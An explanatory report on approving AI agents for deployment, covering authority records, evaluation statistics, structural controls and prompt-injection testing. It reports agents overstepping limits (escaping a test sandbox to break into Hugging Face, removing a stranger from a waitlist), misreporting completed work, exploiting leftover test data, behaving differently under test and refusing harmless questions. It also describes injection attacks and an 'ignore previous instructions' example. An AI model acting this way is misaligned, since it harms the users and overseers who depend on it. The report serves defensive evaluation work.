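# Approving AI agents before deployment: behavioural evaluation, structural guarantees and testable gates

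## What an organisation approves when it approves an agent

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools, towards a goal. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, whereas an agent with the goal "deal with today's invoices" may open a mailbox, look up an order, write to a database and send a reply, with the model choosing each step as it goes. Organisations use agents to write software, answer customers, resolve IT requests and handle routine finance work.

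Before an agent acts for an organisation's staff or clients, someone has to decide whether to allow it, and on what evidence. That person might be a head of department, a security officer or the chair of a risk committee. The decision resembles a manager's decision to give a new employee a job description, a login and a spending limit. *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook the World Economic Forum wrote with the consultancy Capgemini, makes the same comparison but notes that an agent has no clear legal status, no moral responsibility and no reputation to lose. Those things can restrain an employee, so the approver has to know what will restrain the agent instead.

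### The parts of an agent

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. The rest of the agent is the surrounding system, which includes the code that runs the agent step by step, the written instructions the code sends to the model, and the tools, which are functions the model can request, such as reading a file or sending an email. The agent needs credentials, which are passwords or digital keys, to log in to other systems. Each credential carries permissions, such as permission to read a database or to change it. Many agents also have a memory, where the code stores information between sessions, and a log of what happened. The agent reads data from sources the organisation controls and from sources it doesn't, such as incoming email.

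Vendors use different terms for these parts, even within one company. *Agent Harness Design* (2026), from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses "harness" for nearly all the software around a model. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), published a week later, uses the word only for the instructions and guardrails, and treats the tools and the environment as separate parts. An approver should check which parts of the system a supplier's safety documents cover.

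### One invoice, from email to effect

For example, a manufacturing company's accounts-payable office might pay several hundred supplier invoices a month. The company wants an agent to read suppliers' emails and invoices, match each invoice to a purchase order (the company's record of what it agreed to buy and at what price), draft the payment, and reply to the supplier. A person in the finance team will still release the money.

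A supplier emails an invoice for 200 steel brackets at €20.90 each, €4,180 in all, and quotes an order number. The agent's code sends the model the instructions, a description of each available tool, and the email with its attachment, all as text. The model responds with a tool call, a short structured request that names the order lookup and supplies the order number. This request has no effect on the finance system until the code reads it and runs the lookup with the agent's credential. The code then sends the result back to the model along with all the earlier text. The invoice and the order agree, so the model issues a second tool call, for a draft payment of €4,180, and the code creates the draft, which is the first change to anything outside the agent. After a third tool call, the code sends the supplier an acknowledgement. The model then returns a closing summary with no tool call,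 so the loop stops.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this division of labour as a contract under which the model "never runs anything on its own". The model receives a description of each tool and the results that come back, but never the tool's code. Ordinary software carries out the model's requests, and whoever controls that software can check, alter or refuse them first. That is usually the organisation, but Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. The organisation's code usually receives a call to one of these tools only after it has finished, so it is worth checking where each tool runs.

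The model chooses its steps as it works, because the code does not fix their sequence. If the supplier had left out the order number, the model might have searched by supplier name or written back to ask for it. Anthropic gives a similar example in which a company's expense system rejects a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The model, which has no information about the cap, asks whether it should fetch the expenses policy before trying again. This flexibility is the reason to use an agent. When every step can be written down in advance, the World Economic Forum recommends plain automation, which is more predictable and easier to maintain.

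### Prompt injection

The instructions in that bundle came from the company and the email came from outside it, but the model receives both as one run of text. In prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing text in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model treats that text as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do so.

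The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which a website visitor types database commands into a form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by marking part of a query as data, which the database will then never run as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and that they may never have one. Developers can still make attacks less likely to succeed. Anthropic trains its models to recognise injected instructions, monitors live traffic for attacks and has outside testers attack its systems, but writes that these safeguards "are not a guarantee".

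If some attacks will succeed, the approver needs to know how much damage one could do. David C defines the worst case as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. This is a concern for the invoice agent because anyone who knows the accounts-payable address can send it text, and its job is to read that text.

An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, includes some simpler failures. The model may call the wrong tool, or the right tool with the wrong input, and an early mistake may carry through every later step. A misread decimal point would turn €4,180 into €41,800 in the draft payment and then in the reply to the supplier.

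### Why the approval covers a deployment

An approver cannot usefully judge whether a model is safe enough until someone specifies what the model can access.

Suppose the company builds three versions of its invoice agent with the same model. The first can only read data and suggest a match to a clerk, so a wrong match wastes a few minutes. The second can also create draft payments, which wait in a queue where a person may catch a wrong draft or approve it without noticing the error. The third can release payments, so a misread decimal point or a hostile email can move money out of the company's account. Read access can also cause harm when combined with other permissions. An agent that can read every supplier's prices and send email can send one supplier another's prices.

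Government security agencies reason in the same way. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, treats an agent's privileges as the direct measure of the risk it can introduce. In one hypothetical scenario, similar to the invoice agent, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's permissions, including the ability to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action is recorded under the agent's own trusted identity. A better model would not have helped much, because the problem was the broad access and the single review.

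The people who can direct the agent matter too. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs security updates has permission to write anywhere on the company's machines. Someone outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs. Its permissions allow the deletion, and nothing in the system checks who is making the request.

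An organisation approves a deployment, which consists of a specific model version with its instructions, tools and credentials, the data it works on and the users it serves. The World Economic Forum sets authorisation at this level, so one agent used in two workflows needs two authorisations. The model itself still matters. The Forum points out that many agents in one organisation may share a model, in which case a single weakness in it affects all of them at once. Evidence about a deployment may stop applying when any part of that deployment changes.

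Official advice differs on how much authority a deployment should have. The five countries' agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that releases payments plainly falls outside that limit, and one that handles supplier records and drafts payments arguably does too. IMDA is more permissive and asks organisations to set the agent's freedom according to the action. It describes how Dayos, an enterprise software company, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The case study reports $121,000 a year in saved licence costs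 and gives no error rate, so it shows that such a division is workable but not how safe it is. For the invoice agent, sorting by action seems more useful, because misreading an order and paying a bill wrongly have such different consequences.

### The authority record

Sorting by action requires someone to write the actions down. An authority record lists what an agent may do, what it may do only with approval, and what it may never do. It also lists the agent's tools, data, versions and owners. The World Economic Forum's version, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, also covers controls, test evidence and monitoring. The core of the invoice agent's record could look like this.

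| Tool | Data it reaches | Permitted | Only with approval | Prohibited | Can the effect be undone? | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox reader | Accounts-payable inbox and attachments | Read new messages | None | Delete or forward messages; open other mailboxes | Reading changes nothing | Accounts-payable manager |
| Order lookup | Purchase orders, delivery records, supplier list | Search and read | None | Edit an order or a supplier's bank details | Reading changes nothing | Head of procurement |
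| Payment drafting | Draft queue in the finance system | Draft a payment that matches an order | Draft a payment that differs from the order | Release a payment | Yes, until a person releases the draft | Finance controller |
| Supplier reply | Supplier addresses on file | Acknowledge an invoice; ask for a missing order number | Discuss a disputed amount or a payment date | Write to any other address; agree to new terms | No | Accounts-payable manager |

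The full record would also include the versions of the model and its instructions, the staff allowed to direct the agent, and the name of the one person who is accountable for the whole deployment.

Bank details have their own prohibition because a fraudster who replaces a supplier's account number needs no further access. The company will then pay genuine invoices into the wrong account, even though every approval is in order. Of the four tools, only the reply tool has an effect that nobody can undo. IMDA makes the same distinction between an agent that schedules meetings, which it can reschedule, and one that emails outside parties. A message promising payment by Friday may also commit the company. It is therefore a consequential action, meaning one that has legal, financial, security or safety effects or is hard to reverse, so a clerk has to approve any reply about dates or disputed sums.

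The record specifies the agent's authority, which is the set of actions open to it. IMDA distinguishes authority from autonomy, the degree to which the agent decides how to pursue its goal. Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and on how closely people are involved. The table would be the same whether the invoice agent followed a fixed procedure for every match or used its own judgement throughout.

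Some tools are too general for a table like this. A computer-use tool lets the model operate a screen, mouse and keyboard, so the model can do nearly anything a person could do with the same login. Nobody can fill in the tool's "permitted" column accurately without first restricting that login.

### How common such approvals are

Many organisations run agents with nothing this specific in place. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries for a January 2026 report, and only 21% said their organisation had a mature governance model for agents. About 80% lacked capabilities such as clear limits on which decisions an agent may make alone, live monitoring, and a full record of the agent's actions. The shortage remained in November, when Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reported on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers by the research firm Vanson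 Bourne. In that survey, 87% said their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI.

General policies are far more common than working controls. EY (2026) surveyed 202 senior decision-makers at large US public companies. Neely (2026), in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, reports that 98% had a formal AI governance policy, and 47% acknowledged that their organisation had at some point bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline. Among organisations that put deployments through a formal assurance review, 92% found problems, and the reviews changed decisions about deployment. EY and Deloitte both sell advice of this kind, and all these figures rest on what leaders report about their own organisations. Still, self-reports are more likely to flatter respondents than to shame them, and the reviews are hard to dismiss as a formality when so many organisations found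 problems through them.

### Two questions for the approver

Marking an action "prohibited" in a table does not by itself prevent the agent from taking it. With the record, the approver has two questions to answer, which require different kinds of evidence.

An approver can learn how an agent usually behaves by watching it work and measuring how often it succeeds. The company could give the invoice agent 500 of last year's invoices and count how many it matches to the right order. If it gets 490 right, the approver can expect it to match about 98% of similar invoices correctly. Some organisations let evidence of this kind decide on its own. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August survey by the news site VentureBeat of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. Of the respondents, 56% said they already let certain changes go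 into live systems on automated test results alone, with no human review, or were building towards that within a year. The July figure was 75%, though such a steep fall in one month may partly reflect who answered the survey.

A structural guarantee is a claim about what an agent cannot do, whatever its model outputs. For example, the agent cannot change a supplier's bank details if it has no tool for editing them and the finance system refuses any edit made with the agent's credential. This is true even if the model misreads an invoice, misunderstands its instructions or follows a hostile email. To establish the guarantee, someone inspects the agent's tools and permissions and attempts the forbidden edit with the agent's own login. Testing the agent on matching invoices would not establish it, however many invoices were used. The guarantee holds only if its assumptions do, for instance that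 no other tool can change the same records.

A rule in the agent's instructions, such as "never change bank details", sounds like an answer to the second question but belongs under the first, because the model will usually, but not always, follow it. Writing about the open-source agent OpenClaw, IMDA prefers to enforce human approval through the system where possible, because the agent may bypass or "forget" a guardrail that exists only in its prompt.

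Organisations often leave the second question open. The Cloud Security Alliance asked 418 IT and security professionals what happens when an agent exceeds its scope, in a survey that The Paypers says was commissioned by the vendor Token Security. Only 11% said they block the action automatically. Another 38% require human approval, and 24% require a log entry, which would record a payment but not stop it. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) covers a survey of 202 IT and security leaders by Enterprise Management Associates for the security company Cequence. In that survey, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but 33% had checked.

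Neither answer can replace the other. An agent that matches 499 invoices out of 500 may still hold a credential that can empty the account, and an agent with tightly restricted permissions may repeatedly draft payments for the wrong amounts, all within its authority. The reply tool requires both kinds of evidence, because code can restrict it to the supplier addresses on file but permission settings cannot ensure that what it writes to those suppliers is true.

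## What an evaluation suite measures

An evaluation suite is a set of test tasks used to measure how an agent usually behaves. Someone runs the agent on the tasks and grades the results to get rates of success and failure. The 500 old invoices were a simple suite. The 98% result depended on which invoices were in the set, how many times the agent tried each one and what counted as a correct match, so an approver who sees only the percentage cannot tell how far to rely on it.

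### The parts of a test

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with specified inputs and success criteria. One task for the invoice agent could begin with the email about the steel brackets. The agent would succeed if it drafted one payment of €4,180 against the right order and acknowledged the invoice.

The task's starting state is a copy of the finance system, containing the order and an empty draft queue, and a mailbox with one unread message. Test software sets up that state, starts the agent and lets it work until it stops. Each attempt is called a trial. The software saves a transcript of every model output, tool call and result, then examines the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end of the trial. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome because an agent can report that it has booked a flight when the database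 holds no reservation. The invoice agent's closing summary could likewise mention a draft payment that doesn't exist.

A grader then decides whether the trial passed. A task may have several graders, and the team chooses whether the agent must satisfy all of them or reach a weighted total. People usually quote the share of trials that passed across the whole suite. This score depends on both the model and the surrounding system, so a supplier's score for the same model with different tools is weak evidence about the agent being evaluated.

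Anthropic's standard for a fair task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it. If the bracket supplier adds €60 for delivery that the order doesn't mention, one clerk might pass the draft and another might send it for approval, so the finance team has to settle the rule before anyone can grade the test. Anthropic also recommends writing a reference solution, a worked answer that satisfies every grader, to prove that the task is possible. When a strong model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is usually broken.

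### Choosing a grader

Code is the best grader for anything with a definite answer. A short program can check that the draft queue holds one payment, for the right amount, against the right order. Code is fast and cheap to run and gives the same result every time, but it may reject a valid answer in a form its programmer did not expect.

Code cannot easily judge whether a reply to a supplier is accurate and polite, so teams often use a second language model to grade free text against written criteria, such as "the reply does not promise a payment date". A model can grade thousands of replies, but its verdicts vary, and someone has to compare a sample of them with human experts' judgements. Anthropic suggests allowing the grading model to answer "unknown" so that it doesn't invent a verdict when it lacks information. Human experts are the most trusted graders, but also the slowest and most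 expensive.

Teams must also decide whether to grade an agent's result or the steps it took. Anthropic advises grading the result, because agents often find valid methods that the test designer did not foresee. That advice suits a developer who wants a more capable agent, but it is not enough for an approver. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent in Australia that was asked to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A grader that checked only for a booking could have passed that run. For the invoice agent, the sensible approach is to allow the steps in any order and use code to search every transcript for actions that the authority record prohibits.

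### AgentDojo

A suite for an agent that reads outside text should include attacks as well as ordinary work. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which researchers still use in 2026, scores both. It simulates four settings: an office with email, calendar and files; a Slack workspace; a travel agency; and a bank. The original version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a file, and 27 injection tasks, which are attacker goals such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The suite pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting, which gives 144 pairs for the bank (16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks) and 629 across all four settings.

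In each pair, the attacker's text sits where a stranger could plausibly put it, such as the body of an email. The researchers also wrote out the tool calls that each user task requires, so that they could place the text in material the agent would read. After the run, code compares the simulated setting with its starting state. One function checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether the attacker succeeded. The researchers did not use a language model as the grader because an injected instruction that fools the agent might also fool the grader.

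AgentDojo reports three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without any harmful side effect.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

An approver needs these scores together, because an agent that did nothing would have an attack success rate of zero. In the 2024 tests, less capable models often seemed harder to attack because they failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they accepted them. One defence stopped the agent whenever a detector flagged an injection, but the detector raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks.

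*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes AgentDojo as having more than 900 pairs and explains a useful control, in which testers also give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request. If the agent cannot achieve the goal even then, its failure under attack is not evidence of resistance.

The manufacturing company could build its own small version. It might pair 50 ordinary invoices with ten attacker goals, such as getting the agent to put another supplier's prices in a reply, and run all 500 combinations.

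### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A model's output varies from run to run, so an agent may pass a task on one try and fail it on the next. Evaluators therefore repeat each task and report the results in two ways. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of tries and the tries are independent. The probability of at least one success in eight tries is 1 − 0.1^8, or almost 100%. The probability of eight successes in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%. The higher figure matters to a programmer who can generate eight versions of a program and keep one that works. The accounts-payable office needs the lower figure, because it has to get every supplier payment right the first time. Even if the agent handles each invoice correctly 98% of the time, a batch of 50 has only a 36% chance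 of containing no errors.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference on current models. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools. The top five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The stricter measure was the probability of answering all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each. On that measure the top five averaged 86%, and the best reached 92.4%.

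The second figure falls so far because it penalises inconsistent answers heavily. The model tries each question six times, and pass^4 is the share of all possible sets of four tries that contain only correct answers. Six correct tries give a score of 1, five give 5/15, or one third, and four give 1/15. The family's score is the product of its four questions' scores, so one wrong answer in 24 reduces it from 1 to one third. The calculation also widens small differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 on the family measure.

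On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest came from inconsistency. Repetition is needed only to find the inconsistency, because one run will reveal any question the model always gets wrong, provided that someone thought to include it.

Many providers let the customer set how much a model reasons before it answers. Kelly and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% on the family measure at low effort and 67.6% at the maximum. If the company tests the invoice agent at the maximum and then lowers the setting to save money, its test results no longer describe the agent in use. Kelly and colleagues also found that errors in visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers, and that extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text. Scanned or photographed invoices should therefore have their own group of tasks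 and their own score.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, and each question stood alone, with no tools or later steps, so the 86% is not an estimate of how often an office agent will go wrong. Individual human raters, who had one try and no calculator, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly.

### What a run without failures supports

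Suppose the invoice agent completes 299 tasks with no failure. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, because a run of successes can be partly luck. The first step in the calculation is to assume a failure rate, p, and work out how likely such a run would be.

If the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 1%, the probability of 299 successes in a row is just under 5%. A team that wants 95% confidence looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have exactly a 5% chance:

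(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value of p is the 95% upper bound. For large n it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. An agent with a failure rate above the bound would complete n trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound.

Any failure raises the number of trials required. To support a failure rate below 1%, a team needs 299 trials with no failures, 473 with one or 628 with two. The team has to choose one of these plans in advance. If it plans 299 trials but extends the run to 473 after seeing one failure, an agent that fails exactly 1% of the time has about a 7.6% chance of passing, instead of 5%.

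The same formula gives a bound for any clean run. The last column below converts that bound into failures per month for an agent that takes 10,000 actions a month, assuming each trial tests one such action.

| Trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in 10,000 actions at that rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 5.8% | 582 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
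| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 1 |

The last column gives the number of failures that the test has not ruled out. It is not a forecast, because the true rate may be far below the bound. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. This is good advice for a developer, since early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, but 50 clean trials are weak evidence for approval because they are compatible with hundreds of failures a month.

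Ten errors in 500 invoices is an accuracy of 98%, but the corresponding upper bound on the error rate is about 3.4%, or 17 wrong matches per 500 invoices. A clerk who checks each draft might cope with that many. Approvers decide at the approval gate whether that rate is acceptable, taking into account the consequences of each kind of error.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula depends on independent trials, on test cases that resemble real work, and on a correct grader.

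Data left over from one trial can affect later ones, so the trials are no longer independent. Anthropic found that Claude gained an advantage on some internal tests by reading the code history from earlier trials. A fault in the test equipment, such as a shortage of memory, can also make many trials fail together. Restoring a clean starting state before each trial prevents most of these problems.

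A test provides less evidence when its tasks are too alike. Suppose the company tests 300 invoices from 30 suppliers, each with its own layout, and the agent's success depends entirely on the layout. The test then contains about 30 independent pieces of evidence, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a clean run rises from 1% to 9.5%. Similarly, running 100 invoices three times each shows whether the agent is consistent on those invoices but adds little information about others.

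An evaluation suite can miss a failure even if it includes very similar tasks. Kelly and colleagues describe one family of spatial questions in which 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three produced 11 in total, so a suite with only those three would have missed most of the errors.

The mix of test cases must also match real use. Suppose that 2% of the company's incoming documents are credit notes, which reduce what it owes, and that the suite contains none. An agent that mishandles every credit note could pass all 299 tests and still fail 200 times in 10,000 documents. A set of invoices also stops being a fair sample once developers have corrected the agent until it passes them. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private so that developers cannot tune models to them.

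Attacks are harder still to sample, because an attacker chooses the case. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) used AgentDojo to place the same malicious text either in the result of a tool call or in the description that tells the model what the tool does. They tested 13 models, and in 35 of the 78 possible pairs, the model that was safer under one condition was less safe under the other. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through tool results and 74.6% through descriptions, while attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 54.9% of the time through tool results and 6.8% through descriptions. For most models, testing only tool results understated the worse of the two risks by little or nothing (the median was 1.4 percentage points), but an approver would not know in advance whether their model was one of these.

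The invoice agent faces both routes if the company buys one of its tools from an outside vendor, because the vendor writes the tool's description. Even a suite that tests both routes uses a fixed set of attacks, whereas a real attacker can revise an attack after each failure. Some models also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

Grading errors can distort a score in either direction. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether an agent can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After the team fixed the faults and ran the model in a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%.

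A grader that is too strict wastes time, but one that is too lenient can get an unsafe agent approved. If the grader notices only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, so 299 trials with no recorded failures support a rate below 2%, not 1%. Kelly and colleagues checked whether their grader was too strict by having a second model review answers it had marked wrong, and the second model judged only 3% of them possibly right. An approver also needs to check for leniency by having a person read a random sample of the runs that passed.

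### Very low failure rates

Engineers faced the same problem long before AI agents, when aircraft makers began using software for flight controls. A common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By the formula above, establishing that rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years on one machine.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing could reach such figures. They also rejected the idea of solving the problem by running several independently written programs and voting on their outputs. The tiny failure rate obtained by multiplying the programs' individual rates is valid only if the programs fail independently, and demonstrating that would also take an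 infeasible amount of testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that if a system has run for a given time without failure, someone with no other information should expect only about an even chance of it running that long again without failure. Good development practice, experience with similar systems and formal proof can all add confidence, but they thought none could support a claim as strong as one failure in a billion hours.

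By their reasoning, an invoice agent that handles 500 invoices perfectly in its first month has roughly an even chance of a perfect second month, if the company knows nothing else about it. Agents can be tested faster than aircraft, since a trial may take only minutes and many copies can run at once, but invoices with known correct answers are scarce. To support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need 29,956 trials without a failure, which is five years of invoices at 500 a month. It could generate artificial invoices, but then its conclusion would depend on how closely they resemble real ones.

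Testing is still useful for everyday errors. A suite of a few hundred tasks can support a claim that an agent mismatches fewer than 1% of invoices, and a person still reviews the drafts. But a suite of that size cannot show that the agent will practically never change a supplier's bank details.

### What Singapore asks organisations to test

Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework, the current one, dates from May 2026 and was updated in June. In it, IMDA asks organisations to test an agent for safety and security before deployment, and lists four things to consider. The examples in the table apply them to the invoice agent.

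| What to test | What it means | A test for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task execution | The agent completes the whole job accurately | Draft the €4,180 payment and acknowledge the invoice |
| Policy compliance | The agent follows procedures and asks for approval when required | Send the invoice with an extra €60 for delivery to a clerk |
| Tool calling | The agent calls the right tools, with the right permissions and inputs, in the right order | Look up the order before drafting the payment |
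| Robustness | The agent responds sensibly to errors and unusual cases | Handle an order lookup that returns no result |

IMDA also wants organisations to test whole workflows as well as final outputs, and to test cooperating agents together. It asks them to look for rare but serious behaviour by repeating tests, varying the data and making small changes to the inputs. The guidance gives no pass marks or numbers of runs, so an organisation could follow all of it with 20 trials or 20,000. The calculations above can help organisations set these numbers.

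One of the framework's case studies describes a well-aimed test. City Developments, a property company, has an internal agent that answers questions about its business. The company wanted to know whether employees could use the agent to get information outside their own area. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested seven user accounts against four areas of data. Testers logged in with restricted accounts and worked towards forbidden subjects over several messages, for example by asking about a hotel's revenue from a property account. They compared the answers with those that authorised users received. They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its own hidden instructions to see whether it would complete them.

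IMDA recommends test environments that are as close as possible to the live one, but warns against giving an agent access to real systems too early. Chee reports that OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI software repository Hugging Face to complete a task. The invoice agent's test copy should therefore have no connection to the bank or to real suppliers' addresses.

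In October 2026 IMDA added a starter kit for testing agents. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists the kit's four steps: identify risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, then keep monitoring and retesting. The kit has testers examine the agent's actions throughout a task, including the data it reads and whether it respects its permissions. This is closer to what an approver needs than Anthropic's advice to grade mainly the result.

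### Where evaluation works well

Evaluation is the only practical way to find out whether an agent is good at its job. Inspecting its permissions cannot show how often it reads a smudged order number correctly. A suite also lets the company compare two models, or compare an agent with the company's own clerks, on the same work.

Suites are equally useful for finding regressions, which are tasks an agent handled before a change but fails after it. Anthropic recommends keeping a separate regression suite with a pass rate close to 100%, so that any drop is a warning. A company that changes its invoice agent's instructions can rerun the same invoices and inspect the ones that went from right to wrong.

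Testing can also reveal an agent that is too cautious. Anthropic advises teams to include cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it shouldn't. It drew this lesson from its work on web search, where the model had to learn when to search and when to answer from what it knew. If a suite contained only suspicious invoices, an agent could score well by sending every invoice to a clerk. Kelly and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 refused outright in 1.6% of its attempts at harmless questions, which lowered its family score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

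Finally, tests find faults that nobody had thought to look for. One failed trial proves that a failure can happen, and its transcript may show why. Google and several Singapore government agencies tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance. IMDA reports that in a significant number of cases the agent put unnecessary personal details into the application. The testers read its recorded reasoning and found that it sometimes treated everything it had been given as required. Developers can respond to such a finding by writing a more specific instruction and then adding the case to the regression suite.

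## Why wider test coverage may not settle a question about architecture

A regression suite grows each time developers add a failure to it, but a larger suite does not necessarily show an approver what the agent cannot do. Coverage is the share of a listed set, such as scenarios, tools, known risks or code paths, that the tests exercise. A suite for the invoice agent could cover every kind of invoice the company received last year and still provide no evidence about whether the agent can change a supplier's bank details.

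### The argument and its premises

The case against relying on coverage for such a question has three premises:

- A suite samples runs. Each trial is one run of the agent and provides evidence about similar runs.
- A question about architecture concerns every run and every route to a resource. The agent is unable to change bank details only if the system blocks every route to them, including routes that no run has used so far.
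- New scenarios need not use new routes.

If all three are true, a clean result on any number of scenarios leaves the question open.

A route is the combination of tool, credential and service through which a request takes effect. Suppose the company removes the agent's access to the screen where staff edit bank details. The agent's payment-drafting tool uploads files through a service that also accepts updates to supplier records, so the agent still has another route to the bank details. The company then doubles its test suite from 500 invoices to 1,000, adding new languages, currencies and layouts. The suite passes without testing this route, because all 1,000 runs upload ordinary payment files.

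A test suite samples runs, so even a long series of clean runs can miss a rare event, while an attacker who discovered the route to that event could try to use it every time. A tester can check the route without waiting for the model to make the request, by logging in with the agent's credential, uploading a supplier file and seeing whether the finance system accepts it. This tests the surrounding system, which usually gives the same answer to the same request, so one attempt can settle the question for that route until someone changes the configuration.

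The premise about every run applies only to claims that something cannot happen. To check such a claim, the approver needs a list of the routes by which it could happen. Someone can write that list for the invoice agent, which has four tools and a few credentials, although a general computer-use tool would make it far longer. Nobody can list everything a supplier might send or every mistake the model might make. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that evaluation alone cannot provide the assurance that safety-critical uses demand, because an agent's possible failures are open-ended.

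The premise about new scenarios is the weakest of the three, because some new scenarios use new routes, depending on how they are produced. Rewording an invoice adds no routes, but asking the agent to work with a different service may add several.

### Microsoft's banking agent

Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* (August 2026) describes a case in which varying the service exposed a fault. The study examined a demonstration customer-support agent for a bank and used two open-source tools that Microsoft had released in June. One, ASSERT, turns a written requirement into test conversations, runs them on the agent and records each tool call. The other, Agent Control Specification (ACS), is a format for rules that software outside the model applies at set points in a run. Microsoft's *Introducing Agent Control Specification* explains that developers otherwise scatter such rules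 across prompts, application code, classifiers and policy engines.

The bank required verified authorisation for reading or changing the data of any entity with a sensitive risk tier. The risk tier is a label on each record, and its sensitive values are "high net worth", "VIP" and "restricted". The agent worked with deposit accounts, loans, brokerage records and client records.

Deposit accounts had a sound authorisation check that ran on the server, applied a fixed rule, and had passed its developers' tests. If the bank added a new VIP deposit account, the check covered it automatically. But the loan, brokerage and client-record services came later, and none of them called the check. A user could ask the agent to prepare a loan change without checking authorisation, and the agent might comply.

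Microsoft writes that "the code was correct where it ran". A test suite confined to deposit accounts could have passed however many tests it contained. ASSERT found the fault because the requirement didn't specify an account type, so the generated conversations covered all four types.

Microsoft then ran a fixed set of 72 prompts on three versions of the agent. It counted violations of the requirement and failures to handle permitted requests properly.

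| Version of the agent | Requirement violated | Permitted requests mishandled |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 8% | 0% |
| With a defensive prompt | 6% | 0% |
| With an ACS rule outside the model | 0% | 0% |

If these are shares of all 72 prompts, the violations numbered about six, four and none. The defensive prompt's two fewer violations could easily be luck, but the rule's six fewer are harder to explain that way. If the rule had no effect, and each of the six prompts was equally likely to fail in either version, the chance that all six failures would occur in the version without the rule is 1 in 64.

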